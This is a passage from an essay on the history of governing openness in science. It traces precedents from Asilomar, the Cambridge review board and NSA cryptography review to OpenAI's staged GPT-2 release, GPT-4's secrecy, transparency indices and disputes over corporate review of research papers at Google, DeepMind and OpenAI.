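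About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. Most were molecular biologists from the United States and other countries. The organisers also invited a few lawyers and admitted journalists, who agreed not to publish until the meeting ended. Hardly anyone represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed restrictions. On the last evening the lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if an experiment injured someone.

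The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should not be done for the time being. The precautions included sealed cabinets, controlled airflow and the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, so the participants discussed gene splicing almost entirely in terms of laboratory safety.

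In a 2008 *Nature* article, Berg defended Asilomar as responsible self-restraint. He argued that scientists had won public trust by raising the alarm themselves, and that years of experiments had followed without the feared harm. This history suggests that a short public pause need not cripple a field, but it does not show that the precautions were necessary, since the experiments may have been fairly safe all along.

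Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. Historians including Susan Wright have argued that biologists kept control of the problem by defining it as one of technical safety, which left little for politicians to decide. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research in 1977. Many scientists lobbied against them, and none became law.

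Both readings fit the evidence. The biologists disclosed a possible danger before anyone forced them to, which is hard to explain if they cared only about avoiding regulation. But they also chose the questions and most of the people who would answer them.

### The Cambridge citizens' board

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say in gene-splicing research because Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory there for experiments at the third of four containment levels. Harvard biologists publicly disagreed about the plan. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, and asked the scientists to avoid jargon because he and most others in the room were not scientists. After a second hearing in July, the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work and later extended the halt. The city also set up the Cambridge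 Experimentation Review Board.

The board's eight members, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, included a businessman, a nurse, a doctor and a structural engineer. They read background papers, visited laboratories and heard from scientists on both sides through the autumn. At one session, supporters and opponents questioned each other while the board listened. The members could see where experts disagreed and how each side answered objections, which they could not have learned from a briefing by Harvard alone.

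In January 1977 they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with additional conditions. Laboratories would have to train their staff, test the bacteria they used and include a community representative on their safety committees, and a city committee would oversee the work. In February the council put the recommendations into an ordinance, which was the first American local law on the subject.

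The board considered only whether the research was safe enough for the city, not the wider ethical debate. Its members reached nearly the same judgement as the NIH's experts but asked for more monitoring. The result is evidence against the fear that laypeople will simply ban research when they learn of a technical risk. Many biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, so local regulation evidently did not drive them away, though Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would have attracted them in any case.

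### Cryptography and the NSA

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced research on codes, and they did it in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which people can exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The following year three MIT researchers, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, found a practical way to do it. British intelligence had known an equivalent method since 1973 and kept it secret until 1997, but this did not prevent the MIT researchers from discovering it independently.

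In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of this research on cryptography. He warned that discussing it at international meetings or sending papers abroad might break the law on arms exports. He wrote as an ordinary member of the institute, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied telling him to write. MIT delayed mailing copies of its paper while lawyers examined the question. At a conference that October, Hellman presented work on behalf of two of his students because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

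The government could restrict inventors more directly, because a 1951 law let it order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. Anyone who disobeyed risked prison. In 1978 the government issued such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. It withdrew both orders within months, after the inventors protested publicly.

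In 1979 Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, argued publicly that unrestricted publication could help foreign governments strengthen their codes, so that the NSA could no longer read their messages, and might also expose weaknesses in American codes. Outsiders had trouble judging this because the evidence would have been a list of codes the agency could break, and revealing that list would have caused the harm Inman feared.

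The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at the NSA's request. Its members came from universities and professional societies, and the NSA's general counsel also took part. The agency wanted a law requiring authors to submit certain papers for review, but the group recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold a passage and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee would consider disputes, but authors could still publish.

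Supporters hoped that voluntary review would protect the freedom to publish. The NSA would see papers early and have a chance to persuade authors, which would weaken the agency's argument for a compulsory law. A researcher who disagreed could ignore the agency's request without committing a crime. If the system failed, Congress could still legislate, but Congress would have to show that persuasion had not worked.

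Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that the NSA had not demonstrated the harm it claimed, and that restraints would hold back research that businesses and individuals needed to protect their data. He also had some legal support, because Justice Department lawyers had advised in 1978 that using the arms-export rules to license the publication of cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The universities may therefore have made a concession to avoid a law that the courts would have struck down. But they could not be sure of that, and a test case might have taken years and put a researcher at risk of prosecution.

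The system was voluntary, as the physicists' had been, and some authors did not submit their papers. The NSA asked for changes to only a small share of those it received, and open research in cryptography grew quickly during the 1980s. Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, wrote a paper on new ciphers, and in 1989 Xerox decided not to publish it after the NSA objected. A reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

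### What carries over to private companies

AI companies face almost the same difficulty as Joliot. A company that withholds something for safety loses money if a competitor sells the same thing, and it has little reason to trust a competitor's promise not to. There are fewer frontier developers than there were physics laboratories in 1939, which should make an agreement easier to reach, but one capable company outside the agreement could still defeat its purpose.

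Competitors can also learn from silence, as Flerov did, because they may notice when a company stops writing about a subject. They learn less from a company that has never published much, because they won't notice its silence on subjects it never wrote about.

An AI company's incentives are quite different from the physicists'. Breit promised his authors eventual credit because they lost something by withholding a paper, and they had every reason to publish it when the danger passed. A company may gain from keeping the same result secret indefinitely, so it needs a deadline or an outside reviewer more than the physicists did. The cryptographers accepted voluntary review so that they could keep publishing, whereas a company that offers voluntary reports in place of a legal duty keeps its freedom not to publish.

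The Cambridge board also had access to independent experts. Harvard's critics understood the proposed experiments and could testify against them without losing their jobs. But the people who know most about an unreleased AI model usually work for its developer and owe it confidentiality. A citizens' board for frontier AI would need a legal right to see documents, and staff who spoke to it would need protection.

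Biologists at universities followed the NIH guidelines partly because they could lose their grants for breaking them. Private companies did not depend on those grants, so the guidelines did not bind them, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, extended its own rules to companies in 1981. AI developers fund most of their research with investors' money and revenue from customers, so a government that wants to see their results has to require disclosure by law or contract.

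## GPT-2 and GPT-4: how OpenAI came to publish less

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company with no investors to satisfy and $1 billion committed by donors. OpenAI (2015) promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world. A little over seven years later, OpenAI released GPT-4 without revealing the model's size or how it had chosen the training data.

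### The founding promise and the Charter

OpenAI's leaders discussed publishing less almost from the start. In a 2016 email to Elon Musk, then co-chair, research director Ilya Sutskever wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company. Musk alleged in the suit that OpenAI had effectively become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft, according to Fortune (2024).

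Sutskever had added in brackets that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI's post cut the quotation just before those words, but VentureBeat printed them. So at least one founder valued openness partly because it attracted researchers, and a company may need that help less as it grows.

OpenAI gave the public a different account in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. It wrote that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI did not give competition as a reason to publish less. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help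 it.

By then OpenAI's leaders had concluded they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power, and had discussed setting up a for-profit company. They announced one in March 2019, a month after OpenAI first withheld a model on safety grounds.

### GPT-2, released in four stages

OpenAI had trained that model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. It had 1.5 billion parameters, which are numbers that are adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of those numbers, called weights, can run the model or train it further without asking its developer.

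On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

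OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed what to do. GPT-2 had obvious faults. It produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

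Over the next nine months OpenAI released the larger versions one by one.

| Parameters | Released | Average credibility score of its news stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | not tested |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older articles use different numbers for the same models.

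Four research institutions could study the larger GPT-2 models before the public had them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, summarises the contract with these partners. A partner had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without written approval. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds, not to protect its business. The terms were still stricter than the voluntary review that American cryptographers had accepted from the NSA, because the cryptographers could publish over the agency's objections.

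### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI reported in August that, in an early study, 72% of one group judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked out the better samples, which made the model look better, although a propagandist would presumably do the same.

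Kreps and McCain then replaced the human editor with a program that cleaned up the models' output. They had each model continue the first sentence of a *Times* report about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into the scores in the table. One reader noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others explained mistakes away, and nobody wrote that they thought a machine had written the story.

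The gap between the two largest models was small enough to be due to chance, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the largest. The gap between the 355-million and 774-million-parameter models was much bigger, but Kreps and McCain wrote up that comparison in October, after OpenAI had released the 774-million model. OpenAI announced that release in August, in a post that also said the earlier credibility results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". The measurements evidently influenced the release schedule but didn't determine it. They also came from stories on a single subject, and readers may find a story credible without changing their minds.

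OpenAI also tried to build software that could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A better detector reached about 95% for the largest model. OpenAI thought a website would probably need at least 99.9%. To see why, suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a site, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. It would catch 95 of GPT-2's posts, but it would also wrongly flag 495 posts written by people.

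Someone could make GPT-2's text even harder to detect by training the model further. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one detection method fell from about 84% to 76%. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies, and it soon produced propaganda mostly consistent with each.

People could have misused GPT-2, but OpenAI found little sign that they did. Its staff watched public forums where people organised disinformation and harassment, and saw some discussion of misuse, mostly by people with little technical knowledge. This discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to press coverage of the original announcement, an example of Bostrom's point that a warning can draw attention to the danger. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse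 so far".

The absence of visible harm is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI said it could not rule out secret work by governments or sophisticated criminals, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. It had also kept the largest version from the public for the whole period, so the absence of visible harm could mean that the model was fairly harmless or that the delay had worked.

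### Objections from other researchers

Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and critics suspected that it wanted publicity. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay, saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a language model later that year, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they made openness more important, because researchers needed the tools to study misuse and guard against it.

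OpenAI's findings partly support the charge of exaggeration, since by November it had concluded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". But if OpenAI had been interested only in publicity, it would have had little reason to publish that conclusion, or to emphasize its own uncertainty in February.

Opinion was divided from the start. An essay in the online magazine The Gradient called the announcement the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source", while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in the same magazine, defended the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching and research group fast.ai published the day after the announcement, argued for release but did not claim to settle the question.

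The decision also made it harder for other scientists to check OpenAI's results by reproducing GPT-2, because they could not repeat the training exactly without the data and code. In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of GPT-2, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated the model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

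OpenAI partly addressed the objection in May, when it released about 250,000 samples of text from each model under each of two settings, along with part of the training data, so that outsiders could study GPT-2's biases and work on detection. In November it conceded that it could not stop determined people from copying the model. Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted the field to have one complete example of a staged release. Unlike the Columbia physicists in 1939, OpenAI kept withholding its work after others had published, though there was probably little left to protect.

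Academics also complained that few of them could afford to train such a model and that OpenAI chose who got early access. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that private sharing should not excessively harm researchers with little computing power, and suggested vetting people once for access to several models. But they noted that every extra partner made a leak more likely. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

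*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested letting a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Researchers who published unflattering results would then have less reason to fear that the developer would deny them access next time. OpenAI's contract offered no such protection, since either side could end it with 30 days' notice.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

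Much of the argument about GPT-2 drew on computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish later. OpenAI described its policy as "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the comparison was sound.

They proposed comparing how much a publication would help people who want to cause harm with how much it would help people trying to prevent it. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. They gain most if they can apply a result but could not have found it themselves. Defenders gain if they would not otherwise have known of the danger, if a good defence exists, and if they can put it in place cheaply.

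Criminals may well find a web browser flaw themselves, because new flaws keep appearing in software and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery. The browser's maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and most users' computers install it automatically. Publishing the flaw will often do more good than harm if the maker gets a warning first.

In their AI example, criminals committed fraud by using software to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can fix with a software update. A phone company might try to detect artificial voices, but it would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Publishing a better method of imitating voices therefore gives fraudsters something they can use immediately but may teach defenders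 little they can act on.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They reasoned from examples and did not measure how often this happens. They also did not weigh the other benefits of publication, but noted that openness lets outsiders see laboratories' projects, which they need to do to hold the laboratories to account.

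The scientific insight in a publication is most useful to experts who nearly had it already, while code helps people with less skill and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. This helps explain why OpenAI described GPT-2 but withheld its weights. A government's researchers could have built their own version from the paper, but a small-time spammer would probably have needed the trained model.

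Scientists often say that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Fermi argued this way when he thought there was no secret left to keep. Shevlane and Dafoe advised researchers to set this argument aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That advice is sensible if the field can coordinate, but Szilard could not get even a handful of laboratories to coordinate.

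The comparison with software has become more apt in one respect since 2020, because Anthropic's Mythos model exposed flaws in ordinary software, which its makers can repair. The number of flaws made this difficult, since a maker who can fix one in a few weeks may not be able to fix hundreds.

### What researchers thought they should share

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2. Most respondents supported openness in general, but 59% also supported prepublication review for work with "some chance of adverse impact". While 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said they must always share the trained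 model.

By that standard, OpenAI handled GPT-2 much as most respondents would have wanted, since it described the methods and delayed releasing the model. But only 524 of the 3,030 people contacted answered any of the survey, and those who care about ethics or policy may have been more likely to reply. Support for review also depends on who reviews the work. The respondents trusted scientific associations more than technology companies, although OpenAI was among the companies they trusted most.

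### GPT-4 and its two reasons

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI had spent six months training the model to respond more safely, so its staff must have had a working version for at least that long. Some of the public had already used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft had built it into the chatbot in its Bing search engine. The two companies confirmed this only when they announced the model.

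The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's abilities, limitations and safety. It describes how OpenAI built GPT-4 in little more than general terms that would fit most language models of the time. The model uses the common Transformer design, and OpenAI trained it to predict text from public and licensed sources, then refined it using human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details of the model's size and design, hardware, computing power, training data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

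Outsiders had to guess how large GPT-4 was. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) extrapolated from earlier models to estimate roughly 17 trillion parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. A model of that size would have needed about 60 times as much training text as OpenAI had for GPT-3. The estimate depended on several assumptions, and only OpenAI could say how far off it was.

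The two reasons are hard to separate. The omitted technical details would mainly help another developer build a similar model. Someone who wants GPT-4 to write phishing emails needs access to the model, which OpenAI was selling, and has no use for its parameter count, so a fear of ordinary misuse would not explain the omissions. Another developer's model could be dangerous if that developer took fewer precautions, or if it made everyone hurry. It would also take customers from OpenAI. A company worried about either problem would therefore leave out much the same details.

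Safety is a more convincing reason for some omissions than for others. Publishing a training method might let a careless developer catch up quickly. The danger of publishing a list of data sources is less clear, although a good selection of data is valuable to competitors. Such a list could also expose a company to legal claims. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) points out that secrecy about training data makes it difficult to tell which copyrighted works a developer has used. Legal risk may therefore be a third motive for secrecy, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced OpenAI's decision.

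OpenAI could have made the safety reason more credible by showing the details to someone independent. It said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency, but did not say who or when. Breit had promised the uranium physicists that their papers would eventually appear, and OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 model within nine months. The GPT-4 report set no date for publishing anything further. It also gave competition as a reason for secrecy, which the Charter had not.

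In 2026 OpenAI issued new principles. According to an index.vn comparison of the principles with the Charter, they describe "an expansion of our long-held strategy of iterative deployment", in which society adjusts to each new level of AI in turn. Under this strategy the public learns about AI mainly by using it. Sutskever had proposed something similar ten years earlier, when he wrote that everyone should benefit from AI but need not see the science.

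### Transparency across the industry since 2023

A series of studies led by researchers at Stanford University, beginning with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), suggests that secrecy like that around GPT-4 is common. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses, and they include all of today's frontier models. The researchers score each developer out of 100, using 100 indicators of whether it discloses particular information. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it.

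| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 40 |

The ten developers in the first edition scored 37 on average. For the second edition, the researchers asked 19 developers to submit their own reports on the indicators, and 14 did, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The average rose to 58, and the researchers concluded that their index, along with other pressure, was making companies more open. In the third edition, the latest so far, the average fell to 40, reversing most of the gain.

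The rise and the fall may both be smaller than they look. The researchers said from the start that they would adjust the indicators as the technology changed, and the group of companies has changed too. The 2024 average left out five developers that sent no report, and they may well have been less open than the rest. Comparing the same companies on the same indicators would give a better picture of the trend. Even so, an average of 40 in 2025 means that developers typically left more than half of what the researchers looked for undisclosed.

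*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all five placed in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing the scores will push the most secretive companies towards the middle but do little to raise the leading ones.

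Companies tended to report how their models performed in tests of capability and risk, but they said less about how they had run the tests, whether outsiders had taken part, and whether any of the questions had appeared in the training data. A model can do well on questions it has seen before without being able to answer new ones, so a score is hard to interpret without that information. The index records whether a company has disclosed something, but it cannot show whether the disclosure is true.

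OpenAI has kept more closely to the other half of the Charter's prediction. Its researchers now run a blog for safety work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper, according to OpenAI's *Hello World*. The GPT-4 report had cited both safety and competition as reasons for secrecy. When Pachocki decided whether to publish the company's perplexity figures in 2026, those two considerations conflicted, and he chose to publish.

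## Company review of researchers' papers at Google and OpenAI

Readers of the GPT-4 report could see that OpenAI had left out its methods, but if a company stops its own researchers from publishing a finding, outsiders may never learn that the finding exists. Most of what the public knows about such cases comes from journalists, who reported on disputes at Google in 2020 and at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, in 2025.

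### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google added a check for "sensitive topics" to its existing review of scientists' papers for trade secrets and other problems. Employees said the new check began in June. Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters revealed it that December, after seeing internal documents and interviewing researchers, in an article that Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). They reported that Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on any of dozens of subjects. These included bias in Google's own services, systems that recommend content, and software that analyses faces or sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included the oil industry, China, Covid-19 and self-driving vehicles.

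Google's reason, according to an internal web page, was that projects that seemed inoffensive were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". These issues include harm to Google as well as harm to other people. Because the consultation came first, a lawyer or publicist could discourage a study before anyone had written a draft.

Managers also stepped in later. Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The clearest case involved a paper on systems that recommend content, such as videos on Google's YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. In their draft, the authors worried that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published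 version, they instead wrote that the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". They also removed every reference to Google products.

Researchers softened a remark about mistakes in Google Translate in a paper on understanding foreign languages after Google's reviewers asked them to, according to one source. Another group found that AI models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from the web pages used in training, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Their draft described how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. They removed the legal risks after a review involving more than 100 emails, and Google published the paper.

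None of these changes protected a trade secret. Google may have had a fair reason for the last one, since computer scientists are not lawyers and someone suing the company could quote what its employees wrote. But it also removed a warning to readers about what the finding might mean for them.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters article. Four of its researchers said they believed the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of possible harms. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said blocking papers for reasons unrelated to good peer review would lead to "a serious problem of censorship". Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had said earlier that month that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. A count of published papers does not measure such interference, because Reuters had described what Google took out of papers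 it did publish.

### Timnit Gebru's paper on language models

Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, who left in early December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models. Gebru had written it with four Google colleagues and outside researchers, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. They discussed racial bias in such models and the environmental harm of building them. Fortune (2020) noted that Google was already using such a model to produce some of its search results.

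Google and Gebru agree that Google asked her to withdraw the paper after she had submitted it to a conference. They disagree about most of the rest. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints an email from each side.

Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before she began it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. In two months those teams had only asked her for updates. Then a senior manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her own manager could read the criticisms aloud to her from a confidential document, but she could not learn who had written them. She sent a detailed reply, and Google repeated the order.

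Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper and that the authors had allowed one day. Somebody had then approved the paper for submission without waiting for the reviewers, who later decided it ignored too much relevant research. For example, it discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work that made them much more efficient. He said Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone he had consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

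Dean's criticisms were specific enough for another scientist to check against the paper. But authors can usually add missing references before a conference publishes their work, so these criticisms do not fully explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. Because Google kept the reviewers' names and their document confidential, outsiders could not tell whether scientists or publicists had made the decision. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

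Competition is an unlikely explanation. VentureBeat, which obtained a draft, thought the paper simply drew attention to well-understood problems with models that several companies used. A rival would have learned little from it, though Google might still have been embarrassed that its own staff wrote it.

The attempt to stop the paper brought it far more attention. More than 1,400 Google employees joined a protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). VentureBeat (2020) reported that some outside computer scientists refused to review Google's papers for conferences, which rely on volunteer reviewers. The paper came out at a conference in March 2021. Bender did not need Google's permission to publish because she did not work there. A group of only Google employees would have found it harder to go ahead.

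### Google DeepMind's six-month delay

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

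The delay has an obvious commercial purpose, because it gives Google a head start in using its own ideas. Other restrictions are harder to explain commercially. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, and also work that showed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If Google had only wanted to beat OpenAI, it would have had good reason to publish the second kind. Managers may have feared that OpenAI would publish weaknesses in Google's models in return, or that readers would come to distrust all chatbots, but there is no direct evidence for either.

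Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field. DeepMind's statement is compatible with the delay, but it does not address the charge that the company held back unflattering work.

A six-month delay does less harm to outsiders than a ban on publication, which leaves them not knowing what to ask for. After the delay, other scientists can read the paper, test the result and build on it. If the paper gives the date it was finished, they can also see how long they waited.

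If Ball, the former White House adviser, is right that competitors catch up with a frontier model within a few months, a six-month delay could mean that a paper on a model's weaknesses appears after many customers have moved on to its successor. Delays can also prevent publication altogether, even if nobody decides to block a paper, because researchers who need several people's approval may give up, change jobs, or find that their results are too old to interest a journal.

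The rules may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. The company hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026, according to Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers through public information. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

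Other causes probably mattered more. Current and former staff told Nolan about better pay elsewhere, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which is known for publishing its training methods. Someone who mainly wanted freedom to publish would more likely have chosen a university.

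### OpenAI's economists

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he told colleagues that their team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED article. At least one other member of the team had also left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred favourable findings, such as its estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

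OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, in 2024, and that this research covered disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI was putting AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Landymore adds in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" and not only publish research.

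Kwon may have meant that OpenAI should help workers as well as measure job losses. Staff could also have taken him to mean that they should hold back a worrying finding until the company had a remedy to announce with it. That could take a very long time, since an AI company cannot solve unemployment by itself.

Cunningham's message is useful evidence because he wrote it for colleagues, not the press, but only a few words of it are public. Landymore's paraphrase, "propaganda arm", is stronger than what Cunningham wrote. Neither summary of WIRED's article mentions a finished paper on job losses that OpenAI refused to publish. Cunningham also had first-hand knowledge of the favourable research, because he co-wrote work on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, where he now works.

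Cunningham was not the first to complain. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he listed "more freedom to publish" among his reasons but still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work. His economic researchers then moved to Chatterji's team, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. These complaints came from people with different jobs over about two years, which makes it less likely that Cunningham had simply fallen out with one manager.

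### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published on jobs since

In April 2026 OpenAI published *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a study of more than 900 American occupations. For each, Richmond asked whether AI could do much of the work, whether a person would still have to be involved, and whether lower prices would create enough new demand to keep people employed. He placed 18% of jobs at higher risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% might decline in number, though some workers would still be needed, 12% might grow, and 46% would probably change less.

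So OpenAI told the public that employment might fall in occupations that provide 42% of American jobs. A company determined to hide bad news about employment would be unlikely to publish that. But the study came out four months after WIRED's article, and OpenAI may have been responding to the criticism. Richmond also warned that his categories were "not job-loss forecasts".

Some of the figures depend on OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 model, which Richmond used to judge whether each occupation needed a person and to estimate how demand would respond if prices fell by 10%. He called these estimates rough. Another researcher could repeat this with a different company's model and see how many occupations changed category.

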